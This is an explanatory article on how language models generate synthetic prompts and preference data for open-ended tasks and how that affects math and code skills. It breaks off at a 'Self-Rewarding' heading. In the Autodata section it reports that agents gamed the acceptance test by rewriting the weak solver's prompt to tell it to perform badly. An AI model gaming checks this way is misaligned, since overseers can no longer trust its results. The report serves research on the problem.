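# Synthetic instruction and preference data for tasks without verifiable answers, and its effect on mathematics and code

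## What does it mean for a task to have no checkable answer?

In language model training, synthetic data is text written at least partly by a language model. It may be an instruction ("plan a week of cheap dinners for four"), an answer to an instruction, or a preference, which is a judgment that one of two answers is better. Developers use it in post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which can only continue text, into an assistant that follows requests. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three methods: imitation of good answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning against an automatic check.

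Many mathematics problems and a good deal of code can be checked automatically, but much of what people ask for cannot. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 usage study by Chatterji and colleagues that classed 56.4 percent of use as open-ended, a category that includes fiction, advice, brainstorming and explanation. The training signal for such tasks has to come from someone's judgment, and increasingly a model supplies it, sometimes the same model that is being trained. Whether a model trained this way keeps its skill at mathematics and code is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on who or what supplied the judgments.

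### An arithmetic problem, a function and a request for advice

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) gives this example: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? The answer is 4 × 24 ÷ 16 = 6. A training program can take the last number in a model's answer and give a reward of 1 if it is 6 and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to read the reasoning, but some solutions that reach the right number by a wrong route also pass.

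Code needs a different kind of check because many different programs can solve the same problem. One problem from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, asks for a Python function, `incr_list`, that adds one to every element of a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. Comparing a model's program with a stored solution word for word would reject most correct programs. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often overlapped more with the stored solution's text than correct ones did. They ran each program against unit tests instead, which are small pieces of code that feed in an input and compare the output with the expected one. Tests can still miss a bug. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, the final 8-billion-parameter model solves 83.9 percent of Chen and colleagues' problems under the original tests and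 79.2 percent under a stricter set.

Suppose a user writes that their father has early dementia, still wants to drive, and will not discuss it. One good reply might start with the doctor, another with what the car means to him, and a third with the law. There is no stored answer to compare them with and no test to run. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) lists factuality, relevance, completeness, organization and style as the things quality depends on in such cases. A person can say which of two replies is better. A reward model, which learns from many such comparisons to score answers numerically, can predict what the person would say. An LLM judge, which is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt, can also compare the replies.

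Beth's cookies and `incr_list` are verifiable tasks because a rule or a program can check the answer. The question about the father is an open-ended task (the literature also says "non-verifiable") because many answers are acceptable and no reference answer settles which is best. A judge may write a paragraph on what a reply to an open-ended task gets wrong, but standard reinforcement learning keeps only the score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* points out that the training algorithm therefore treats two replies with the same score as identical.

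### Answers that a program can partly check

Many prompts have answers that are only partly checkable. If a user asks for a cover letter of under 200 words that never uses the word "passionate", a program can count the words and search for the forbidden one, but it cannot tell whether the letter would get anybody an interview. *Tulu 3* trained on 14,973 prompts with constraints of this kind, each with its own small verifier. Scores on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, rose slightly, and the paper also documents overoptimization, where a model pushes the checked quantity too far. Even a correct proof can be unreadable, and *Right in the Right Way* (2026) makes the general point that verifiable rewards leave large parts of an answer's quality unconstrained.

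Long answers with factual parts are harder to check. If someone asks what statins do, a checker with a reference text can confirm that they lower LDL cholesterol. But even if every sentence is correct, the answer may focus on the wrong facts, omit the side effect that matters to this patient, or be hard to follow. Developers often respond with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* shows a rubric for a prompt from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit. It includes a hard rule, "Exactly five distinct artifacts", which a program could come close to checking by counting, and a softer principle, "Uses engaging language that stimulates curiosity", which only a judge can apply.

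The same subject can include both verifiable and open-ended tasks. Explaining a proof to a twelve-year-old, for example, is an open-ended task in mathematics. Even when the answer is a number, whether it is marked correct depends on the program that extracts it from the response. *Tulu 3* reports that more lenient answer extraction could change scores on a competition-mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points.

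### How training uses these signals

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in them. It works on any task for which good example answers exist. It doesn't teach the model which of two answers is better, so developers usually follow it with another training method.

A reward model supplies that notion. It is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt with the better one marked. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, there is a 73 percent chance that a person prefers A. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with both rules and a reward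 model. Rules scored its answers in mathematics and code, while a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 preference pairs scored its answers to general requests.

Reinforcement learning then lets the model write answers of its own and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. Left alone, a policy will drift toward whatever text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty:

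$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and helps preserve variety. The penalty can also affect skills outside the training target. When *Tulu 3*'s developers loosened it, the average score across all their benchmarks was typically lower when divergence was higher.

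Most work of this kind in the literature uses one of two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected, and raises or lowers that action's probability accordingly. A second network, the value model, provides the expectation. PPO also clips the update. With a typical setting, raising an action's probability above 1.2 times its old value, or lowering it below 0.8 times, doesn't improve the objective further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0, removing the clipping lowered the average score from 0.82 to −0.39.

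*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model tries the cookie problem four times and gets the right answer, 6, twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four answers were right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The arithmetic is the same when the rewards are scores from a reward model or a judge.

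Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training method but replaces the reward model with a checker. *Tulu 3*, which named the method, gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, on roughly 30,000 prompts. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on grade-school mathematics, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5. Adding a reward model's scores to the checker's rewards made the results noisier and generally worse. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, reports work in which random and even incorrect rewards could substitute for correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. A higher score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model learned from the checker's verdicts.

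### Direct preference optimization, worked once

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalized objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form: it is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Turn that around and the reward becomes β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

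$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other. Training averages this over all pairs.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to produce the other. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. σ(0.3) is about 0.574, so the loss, −log 0.574, is about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, so the policy has made some progress on this pair.

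Two properties of the formula matter for synthetic data. First, if the label is reversed, the same policy has a loss of about 0.85, and the update pushes toward the worse answer more strongly than a correct label would have pushed toward the better one. This is because DPO gives extra weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks opposite to the label. Second, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a margin of 0.3, so the loss can fall while the preferred answer itself becomes less likely.

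DPO does not specify where its preference pairs come from. A person or an LLM judge can label them. For code, test results can also determine the label, with a program that passes its tests preferred over one that fails.

### What the benchmarks measure

Eight benchmarks recur in research on this question. Six have an answer key or a test suite. The other two, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, cover open-ended requests and rely on an LLM judge.

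| Benchmark | What it measures | How it scores an answer |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Replies to 805 instructions typical of chatbot users | GPT-4 Turbo judges them against GPT-4 Turbo's own replies |
| Arena-Hard | Replies to 500 difficult, mostly technical user prompts | An LLM judge compares them with a baseline model's replies |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems of two to eight steps | Final number |
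| MATH500 | 500 problems from mathematics competitions | Final answer |
| AIME | Problems from a hard American high-school contest | Whole number from 0 to 999 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions that defeat most non-specialists | Multiple choice |
| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions, written from a description | Unit tests |
| MBPP | Entry-level Python problems, 500 of them in the test set | Unit tests |

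The length and order of answers can skew a model judge's scores. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that one GPT-4 model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 percent when it was asked for concise answers and 64.3 percent when it was asked for detailed ones. The paper's correction estimates what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long, which narrows the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. That correlation is for rankings of whole models, and a judge can rank models well while getting many single comparisons wrong. Judges also tend to favor answers in a particular position, so Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues,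 2024), runs every comparison twice with the answers swapped. The appeal of model judges is their low cost, since evaluating a model on Arena-Hard took about $20, whereas assembling GPQA's roughly 500 expert-written questions cost over $120,000.

### History: how models came to write the data

In March 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe, which relied on data from people. They wrote demonstrations for SFT and compared answers to train a reward model, and PPO then trained the language model to score well on that reward model. Late that year, two methods moved parts of this work to models. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues had a language model write new instructions from a small human-written set. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticize and revise its own answers using written principles, then fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model also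 chose which of two answers fitted a principle better, and those choices replaced human comparisons in training a preference model. The paper coined the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" for this second step.

Price explains much of the shift to synthetic data. Lambert estimates that one preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and under a cent from a model. By his account, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were too unreliable to generate or grade data, and the practice became common with models of GPT-4's class. Stanford's Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts in 2023, and two years later OpenThoughts 3 had 1.2 million prompts and around 10 billion tokens.

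Lambert says model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in SFT, but leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset. He repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisier than model labels but much less biased. This matters because random errors tend to average out over a large dataset, while a model judge's consistent bias toward long answers does not.

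### Data from the model itself and data from a stronger one

"Synthetic" data can come from a stronger model or from the model being trained. Alpaca's answers came from an OpenAI model much stronger than the one Stanford's researchers were training. People now call this distillation, and a student that improves by it may simply be learning what its teacher knew. When a model trains on data it generated itself, any improvement needs another explanation. The usual one is a generation-verification gap, meaning that a model may be able to pick out good answers more reliably than it can produce them. The best model has no stronger model to learn from, which leaves self-generated data.

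Mixed cases are common, and a label such as "self-improvement" can hide them. The policy may write every answer while a larger model grades them, as often happens when rubrics supply the reward. The larger model's knowledge then enters through the grades. In Constitutional AI, a model judged answers using principles supplied by people. Motwani and colleagues come close to using only self-generated data. Their policy writes short stories, and a frozen copy of the model from before training compares them one criterion at a time. GPT-5.2 judges stories in their evaluation but provides no reward. However, they started from Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model that had already been through its developer's post-training, so "self-generated" describes only the new run's data.

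## How does a model write its own instructions?

Training a model on open-ended tasks takes thousands of prompts. Developers can take them from the logs of real users, pay experts to write them, or have a language model write them. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), a report on the company's model for finance, law and other office work, argues for the last option. Users often leave out details that affect grading. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a grading scheme built on that reading would penalize a model that ranked them by market value. Experts can write tasks without such gaps, but hiring them to cover many subjects is expensive. The company did not train on user logs for comparison, so it has not tested this argument.

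### Self-Instruct: growing a list of tasks

In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang and colleagues used GPT-3, a base model, to generate new tasks from 175 that they and their labmates had written by hand. At each step, a program drew eight instructions from the task pool, six written by people and two generated earlier by the model, and listed them in a prompt. GPT-3 then continued the list, and each instruction it added was a candidate for a new task.

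GPT-3 then wrote the answers too. For most tasks it first invented an input, such as a paragraph to summarize, and then wrote the output. For classification tasks, that order produced too many examples with the same label. When GPT-3 invented sentences for a grammar-checking task, for example, it usually wrote grammatical ones. The researchers therefore had it choose the label first for classification tasks and then write an input to match.

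A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. If "Write a poem about the sea" were already in the pool, "Write a poem about the sky" would be rejected, because the two share five of their six words and score 0.83. "Compose some verses on the ocean" shares only "the" with the first instruction, so it would be accepted even though it asks for much the same thing.

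The process produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92 percent described a valid task, but GPT-3 had written a correct output for only 58 percent. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on 119 language-processing tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Much of this gain probably came from learning the format of an answer, because the original GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant text and did not stop at the right point.

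Wrong outputs do more harm when the model already knows the format, because SFT trains the model to imitate them. For open-ended tasks, several later methods therefore still use model-written instructions but drop the model-written answers.

### Magpie: an empty user turn

Self-Instruct needs examples to show a base model what a user's request looks like. A chat model has already been trained on such requests, so Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, were able to get instructions from one without examples. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continued the text with something a user might type, such as a question about what material to use to build a nest. They then sent each question back to the model in the normal way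 to get an answer. The 8-billion-parameter model produced three million such pairs for about $0.12 per thousand.

Nobody chooses the topics in Magpie. More than half of the prompts from the 70-billion-parameter model were requests for information, followed by requests for creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model has some implicit memory of the instructions in its training data. If so, Magpie would be copying the mix of topics that Meta chose.

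The mix of prompts affected what a student model learned. A Llama-3-8B base model fine-tuned on 300,000 of these examples scored 18.9 on Arena-Hard, against 4.0 for one fine-tuned on a smaller Self-Instruct dataset. But the model trained on the 300,000 examples scored only 47.9 percent on GSM8K, while Meta's chat version of Llama-3-8B scored 71.7 percent. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the small share of reasoning prompts. They generated 150,000 more examples about mathematics, code and reasoning by placing an instruction before the empty turn that described what kind of chatbot the model was. Adding these to the training data raised the GSM8K score to 63.1 percent.

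### CoT-Self-Instruct: plan first, then write

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) returned to seed examples but had the model reason before writing. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final output. For open-ended tasks, the seeds were about 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct sorted them into eight categories, such as "writing and storytelling" or "technical and programming". Each new prompt starts from two seeds in the same category, because pairing a storytelling seed with a coding seed tends to produce an unnatural hybrid.

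Suppose the two seeds are "Write an email asking my landlord to fix the heating before December" and "Help me tell my sister I can't lend her money again". The template has three steps:

1. The model lists what the seeds have in common. Here that might be a message to one person, a relationship that has to survive it, and a point on which the writer can't give way. If the seeds have nothing in common, the model lists the main elements of each.
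2. It writes a plan for a similar prompt. It might keep all three elements, move the setting to work, and make the tone harder to get right.
3. It carries out the plan and writes one prompt, perhaps "My business partner keeps promising clients dates we can't meet. Draft a message that gets him to stop without making him feel I'm taking over."

The Self-Instruct baseline in the same experiments shows the model two seeds and simply asks for one new task.

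For tasks without verifiable answers, the model writes a prompt but no reference answer. Training doesn't need one because a reward model scores whatever the policy writes. This also avoids Self-Instruct's problem of imitating outputs that are often wrong. In a separate version of the method for mathematics, the model writes a question and its final answer together, then solves the question several times from scratch. The researchers discard the question if the majority answer differs from the first one. This check works because correct solutions end in the same number. It wouldn't work for messages to a business partner, because good messages don't share a final answer to compare.

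In the mathematics version, the gain can depend heavily on which model supplies the answers. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions written by Qwen3-4B, the fully post-trained version of the same model. The average score on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.1 to 53.4 percent when Qwen3-4B also supplied the answers, but only to 42.5 percent when the base model supplied them. About 11 of the 17 points gained therefore depended on the stronger model's answers.

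### RIP: judging a prompt by its worst answer

Some model-written prompts are vague, contradictory or impossible to answer. One way to find them is to have a strong model judge each prompt. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *R.I.P*, using Llama 3.1-405B to judge 20,000 human-written prompts from WildChat. Compared with training on all the prompts, training on only those the model approved slightly lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but raised scores on Arena-Hard by three to four points.

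Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP) filters prompts by the answers they produce, not by their wording. If a prompt is unclear, the model has to guess what it means, and some guesses will lead to bad answers. The best of many answers may still be fine, so the worst one is a better sign of an unclear prompt. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct answered each prompt 64 times, and a reward model scored the answers. The filter kept a prompt if its worst answer scored above the median for worst answers, was longer than the median, and was not too far below the best answer. Training with DPO on the 4,538 prompts that remained, out of 20,000, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 57.8 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for the full set.

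The filter removed all of the prompts that GPT-4 Turbo had rated as low in quality, which made up 31.6 percent of the original set. It also removed the 12.3 percent that GPT-4 had refused to answer at least once in three tries, because refusals are short and tend to score low. A model trained on the remaining data can therefore learn very little about when to refuse.

CoT-Self-Instruct uses a simpler version of RIP. For each candidate prompt the policy writes K answers, the reward model scores them, and the lowest score becomes the score of the prompt. Suppose K is 4 and there are three candidates:

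| Candidate prompt | Scores of its four answers | Prompt's score |
|---|---|---|
| Message to a business partner about delivery dates | 2.9, 2.6, 2.5, 2.1 | 2.1 |
| "Write something to my partner about the deadlines" | 3.8, 3.5, 1.0, −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Reminder to a colleague about a meeting | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.6 | 1.6 |

The first candidate is chosen, although the two best answers were responses to the second. Perhaps half of the answers to the second assumed that "partner" meant a spouse. In the actual experiment, the model wrote 32 candidates for each of 5,000 pairs of seeds, and the researchers kept the best candidate for each pair.

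The original RIP applied the same cutoffs to all prompts. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues noticed that this changes the mix of topics, because a reward model's typical scores differ by topic. For example, if the worst answers to storytelling prompts usually score about 2 and the worst answers to programming prompts about 0.5, a cutoff of 1 would keep most of the storytelling prompts and discard most of the programming prompts, including good ones. Comparing each candidate only with others from the same pair of seeds preserves the mix, because every pair contributes one prompt.

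This matters for a model that should keep its skill at code. Yu, Yuan and colleagues had found that their filter, which removed prompts with a large gap between the best and worst answers, removed groups of coding and other technical questions that were not necessarily bad. CoT-Self-Instruct only partly solves this problem. Its 4,000 seeds had already passed through the original filter, so they could not include any good technical prompts that the filter had removed.

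### Results with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct

To compare sources of prompts, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs from each source. The model answered every prompt 64 times, and Athene-RM-8B, a separate reward model from Nexusflow, scored the answers. The researchers adjusted these scores so that the shorter of two similar answers would win. The benchmark scores below are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each graded by GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Before DPO, the model scored 27.1.

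| Source of prompts | Without RIP | With RIP |
|---|---|---|
| People (WildChat) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on synthetic prompts, since training on unfiltered human prompts gave 19.7 of the best run's 27.6-point gain. Planning accounts for most of the rest. A version that only asked the model to reason before writing the new task scored 46.6, no better than ordinary Self-Instruct, so the benefit seems to come from the longer three-step procedure. Filtering the CoT-Self-Instruct prompts added little, raising AlpacaEval 2 scores but slightly lowering Arena-Hard scores under both judges. Filtering helped human prompts more, which Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to those prompts being noisier.

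The researchers also tried online DPO, in which the policy learns from new answers it writes during training instead of from a fixed set of pairs. With this method, training on human prompts scored 63.1 and training on filtered CoT-Self-Instruct prompts scored 67.1. Switching to online DPO raised the score for human prompts by 16 points, far more than any change of prompts did. The human prompts in this comparison were unfiltered, so filtering may account for some of the four-point difference.

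Synthetic prompts had a less clear advantage in an experiment in *R.I.P*. The model wrote 20,000 prompts from filtered human examples, without a planning step, and the researchers then filtered the results. Training on these prompts gave a higher score on AlpacaEval 2 than training on equally filtered human prompts (60.2 against 57.8 percent). It gave lower scores on Arena-Hard (42.1 against 43.1) and on WildBench (42.5 against 45.6), a benchmark taken from real conversations with chatbots.

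The seeds came from people, and Athene-RM-8B both selected the prompts and labeled the preference pairs, so none of this is self-improvement in the strict sense. A prompt does well under this procedure if even the policy's worst answer to it gets a high score from Athene-RM-8B, which may favor topics that the reward model scores leniently. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues tested these Llama models only on the two open-ended benchmarks, so their results don't show what happened to the models' mathematics and code.

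### Autodata: testing each question before keeping it

RIP can reject a bad prompt but can't repair it. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, a paper from Meta, put the test inside the writing process. In their method, Agentic Self-Instruct, a main agent directs four other language models:

- The challenger reads a document and writes a question about it, with a rubric.
- The weak solver, which is the model to be trained, tries to answer several times.
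- The strong solver, a much larger model, tries as well.
- The judge grades all the answers against the rubric.

If the scores are unsuitable, the main agent prompts the challenger for another question, with feedback on what went wrong. Other methods, including the self-play methods POP and SCOPE, also draw prompts from documents.

The first experiment used more than 10,000 computer science papers. Kimi-K2.6 was the main agent and the challenger, and Qwen models with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters were the weak and strong solvers. When Kimi-K2.6 wrote questions in a single pass, as in CoT-Self-Instruct, they were too easy. The weak solver earned 0.677 of the available credit on average, and the strong solver did only slightly better at 0.696, so the weak solver had little to learn from these questions.

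Kulikov and colleagues accepted a question only if the strong solver averaged at least 0.65, the weak solver averaged less than 0.5, and the difference was at least 0.2. Scores of 0.60 and 0.30 would fail despite the wide gap, because a question the strong solver does poorly on may be a bad question. Finding an acceptable question took 6.6 rounds on average, and in 80 percent of the failed rounds the question was too easy. Early questions usually asked for a high-level summary of the paper, while later ones asked about particular steps in an algorithm or the reasons for a design choice.

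In the second experiment, which used court opinions and other legal documents, questions written in a single pass were too hard for the weak solver. It averaged 0.159 and often scored zero on four or all five attempts. The strong solver averaged 0.717, so the first experiment's rule would have accepted most of these questions. But the training method was GRPO, which provides no training signal from a question when all the answers get the same score. The researchers replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that read the pattern of scores and decided whether the weak solver could learn from the question.

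| Average score | Computer science, one pass | Computer science, after the loop | Law, one pass | Law, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver | 0.677 | 0.458 | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| Strong solver | 0.696 | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 | 0.558 | 0.415 |

The loop widened the gap in computer science but narrowed it in law. The more useful change in law was a rise in the standard deviation of the weak solver's scores on a single question, from 7.9 to 12.6 points.

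Both sets of questions made better training data than the single-pass ones. After training on 1,300 computer science questions from the loop, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.632 on a held-out set of similar questions, up from 0.366. Training on the same number of single-pass questions raised its score to 0.500. The questions from the loop also led to a higher score on held-out single-pass questions, 0.774 compared with 0.727.

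The weakness of the computer science result is that Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and the rubrics, gave the rewards during training, and graded the final test. A model could get the same score by learning which answers Kimi-K2.6 rates highly instead of learning computer science.

The legal experiment had a more independent evaluation. It used PRBench-Legal, an existing set of 500 prompts with expert rubrics, and both GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.6 graded the answers. Under GPT-5's grading, the model's score rose from 0.280 to 0.377 after training on single-pass questions and to 0.441 after training on questions from the loop. The strong solver, which had no extra training, scored 0.404. Kimi-K2.6's grades ranked the four models in the same order. Some of the gain may still come from practice for this particular test, because the instructions to the legal question writer named PRBench, described what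 makes its questions hard, and asked for questions like them. The loop also cut the average question from about 1,570 characters to 900, closer to the length of PRBench's own prompts.

A third experiment used mathematics and physics problems with reference answers, and the gains were much smaller. On an outside benchmark, training on problems from the loop raised accuracy from 50.4 to 51.5 percent, and training on single-pass problems raised it to 51.1 percent. The model learned, in part, to finish within its budget of 65,536 tokens. On the held-out problems from the loop, the original model had run out of tokens in about 55 percent of the cases where a wrong answer became right.

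Agents can exploit any fixed test of whether a question is good. Kulikov and colleagues found some of them rewriting the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widens the gap without improving the question, so they tightened the constraints. Some of the computer science questions also depended on specific experimental numbers from one paper, which a model could learn without getting better at reasoning.

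Kulikov and colleagues then had Kimi-K2.6 rewrite the agents' instructions over 233 rounds, keeping the changes that raised the share of acceptable questions on a set of validation papers. On those same papers, the acceptance rate rose from 62.1 to 79.6 percent. One change dropped rubric criteria that subtract points for errors. These criteria had lowered the strong solver's scores without helping to separate it from the weak one.

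### Diversity and difficulty

| Method | Starting material | What makes the prompts differ | What controls difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 hand-written tasks | Random examples, and a filter against near-copies | Nothing |
| Magpie | An empty user turn | Random sampling from the chat model | Nothing, unless developers filter by difficulty afterwards |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | About 4,000 filtered human prompts | A new pair of seeds each time, within eight categories | Similarity to the seeds |
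| Agentic Self-Instruct | Papers and legal documents | A new document each time, and a new angle after each failure | The scores of the two solvers |

Repetition is a problem for all of these methods because each call to the model runs without the output of earlier calls. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes how a model returns to its most probable ideas across hundreds of separate batches. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, does not change which concepts it produces. A ROUGE-L filter doesn't fix this either, because the same idea can return in different words. It helps more to vary the outside material in the prompt, by using a different pair of human prompts, a different document or, in some other methods, a different persona for the model to write as. Agentic Self-Instruct gets its variety from its documents,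 but it tests questions one at a time, so nothing prevents the challenger from writing the same kind of question about a thousand papers.

Varied prompts may also be unlike the ones people write. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared 1,851 model-written questions about a university with 322 questions from its students. The synthetic questions were more diverse by source, drawing on 165 documents, while the students' answerable questions drew on only 53. But the synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. Class schedules accounted for 27.0 percent of the students' questions and 8.3 percent of the synthetic ones, and the academic calendar, a common subject among students, was not a topic in the synthetic set. RIP may widen this difference because it removes unclear prompts. Removing them makes training easier, but real users will still write them.

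The methods partly disagree about how difficult prompts should be. RIP discards a prompt when one model's answers to it vary widely in quality, whereas Autodata's legal loop deliberately increased that variation. The training algorithm may explain some of this. DPO can make a preference pair from almost any prompt, so it can do without those where wide variation is a sign of confusion, while GRPO needs some variation to learn at all. Other research is also divided. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues note in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* that some studies favor preference pairs with a large reward gap and others favor pairs with a small one. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that examples beyond a model's capacity make preference training worse, which fits the legal questions on which the weak solver kept scoring zero. If the right difficulty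 depends on the model, it will also change as the model learns, and questions chosen for the weak solver at the start of training may be too easy by the end.

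## How does a model rank its own answers without an answer key?

In the CoT-Self-Instruct experiments, a separate reward model ranked Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's answers. Other methods have the model under training rank its own answers. They rely on the generation-verification gap, which means that a model can be better at judging answers than at writing them. For example, a model asked for one wedding toast may write a dull one, but if it writes five and can identify the best, it can learn from the difference between that toast and the others.

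### From several answers to one preference pair

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt.
2. The same model, now with a grading prompt, scores or compares them.
3. A program pairs a high-ranking answer with a low-ranking one.
4. DPO trains the model on the pairs.
5. The updated model writes and judges new answers, and the cycle starts again.

Both answers in a pair are then ones the current model might produce. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such pairs worked better than fixed pairs written by other models.

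The answers differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The sampling program divides each token's raw score by a number called the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If one token's raw score is 1 higher than another's, it is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. A low temperature therefore produces near-copies, which leave a judge little to choose between, while a high one produces more variety but also more wrong answers. The methods described here use temperatures from 0.6 to 0.9. The papers mostly report the setting without testing others, so its effect on the trained model is unclear.

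Sampling more answers improves the best one. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of a hundred 2.51. Each extra answer adds less but takes as much compute to write and judge. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answer limits what DPO can achieve, while the choice of rejected answer often matters less. On this view, a wide quality gap between the two helps mainly because it tends to come with a better preferred answer.

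*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) agrees about the preferred answer but gives the rejected one more weight. It recommends rejecting an answer that scores about two standard deviations below the mean, so the very worst of a large sample may be too bad to be useful. It pairs the best of all the answers with the worst of five random ones. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) mathematically derives an ideal source of rejected answers, which should over-represent the kinds of answer that the finished model would give less often. Developers don't have the finished model when they build the pairs, so the result is hard to apply directly.

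All of this advice assumes accurate scores. When the scores are inaccurate, a larger sample is also more likely to include an answer that the judge overrates.

### Self-Rewarding: scoring on an additive scale

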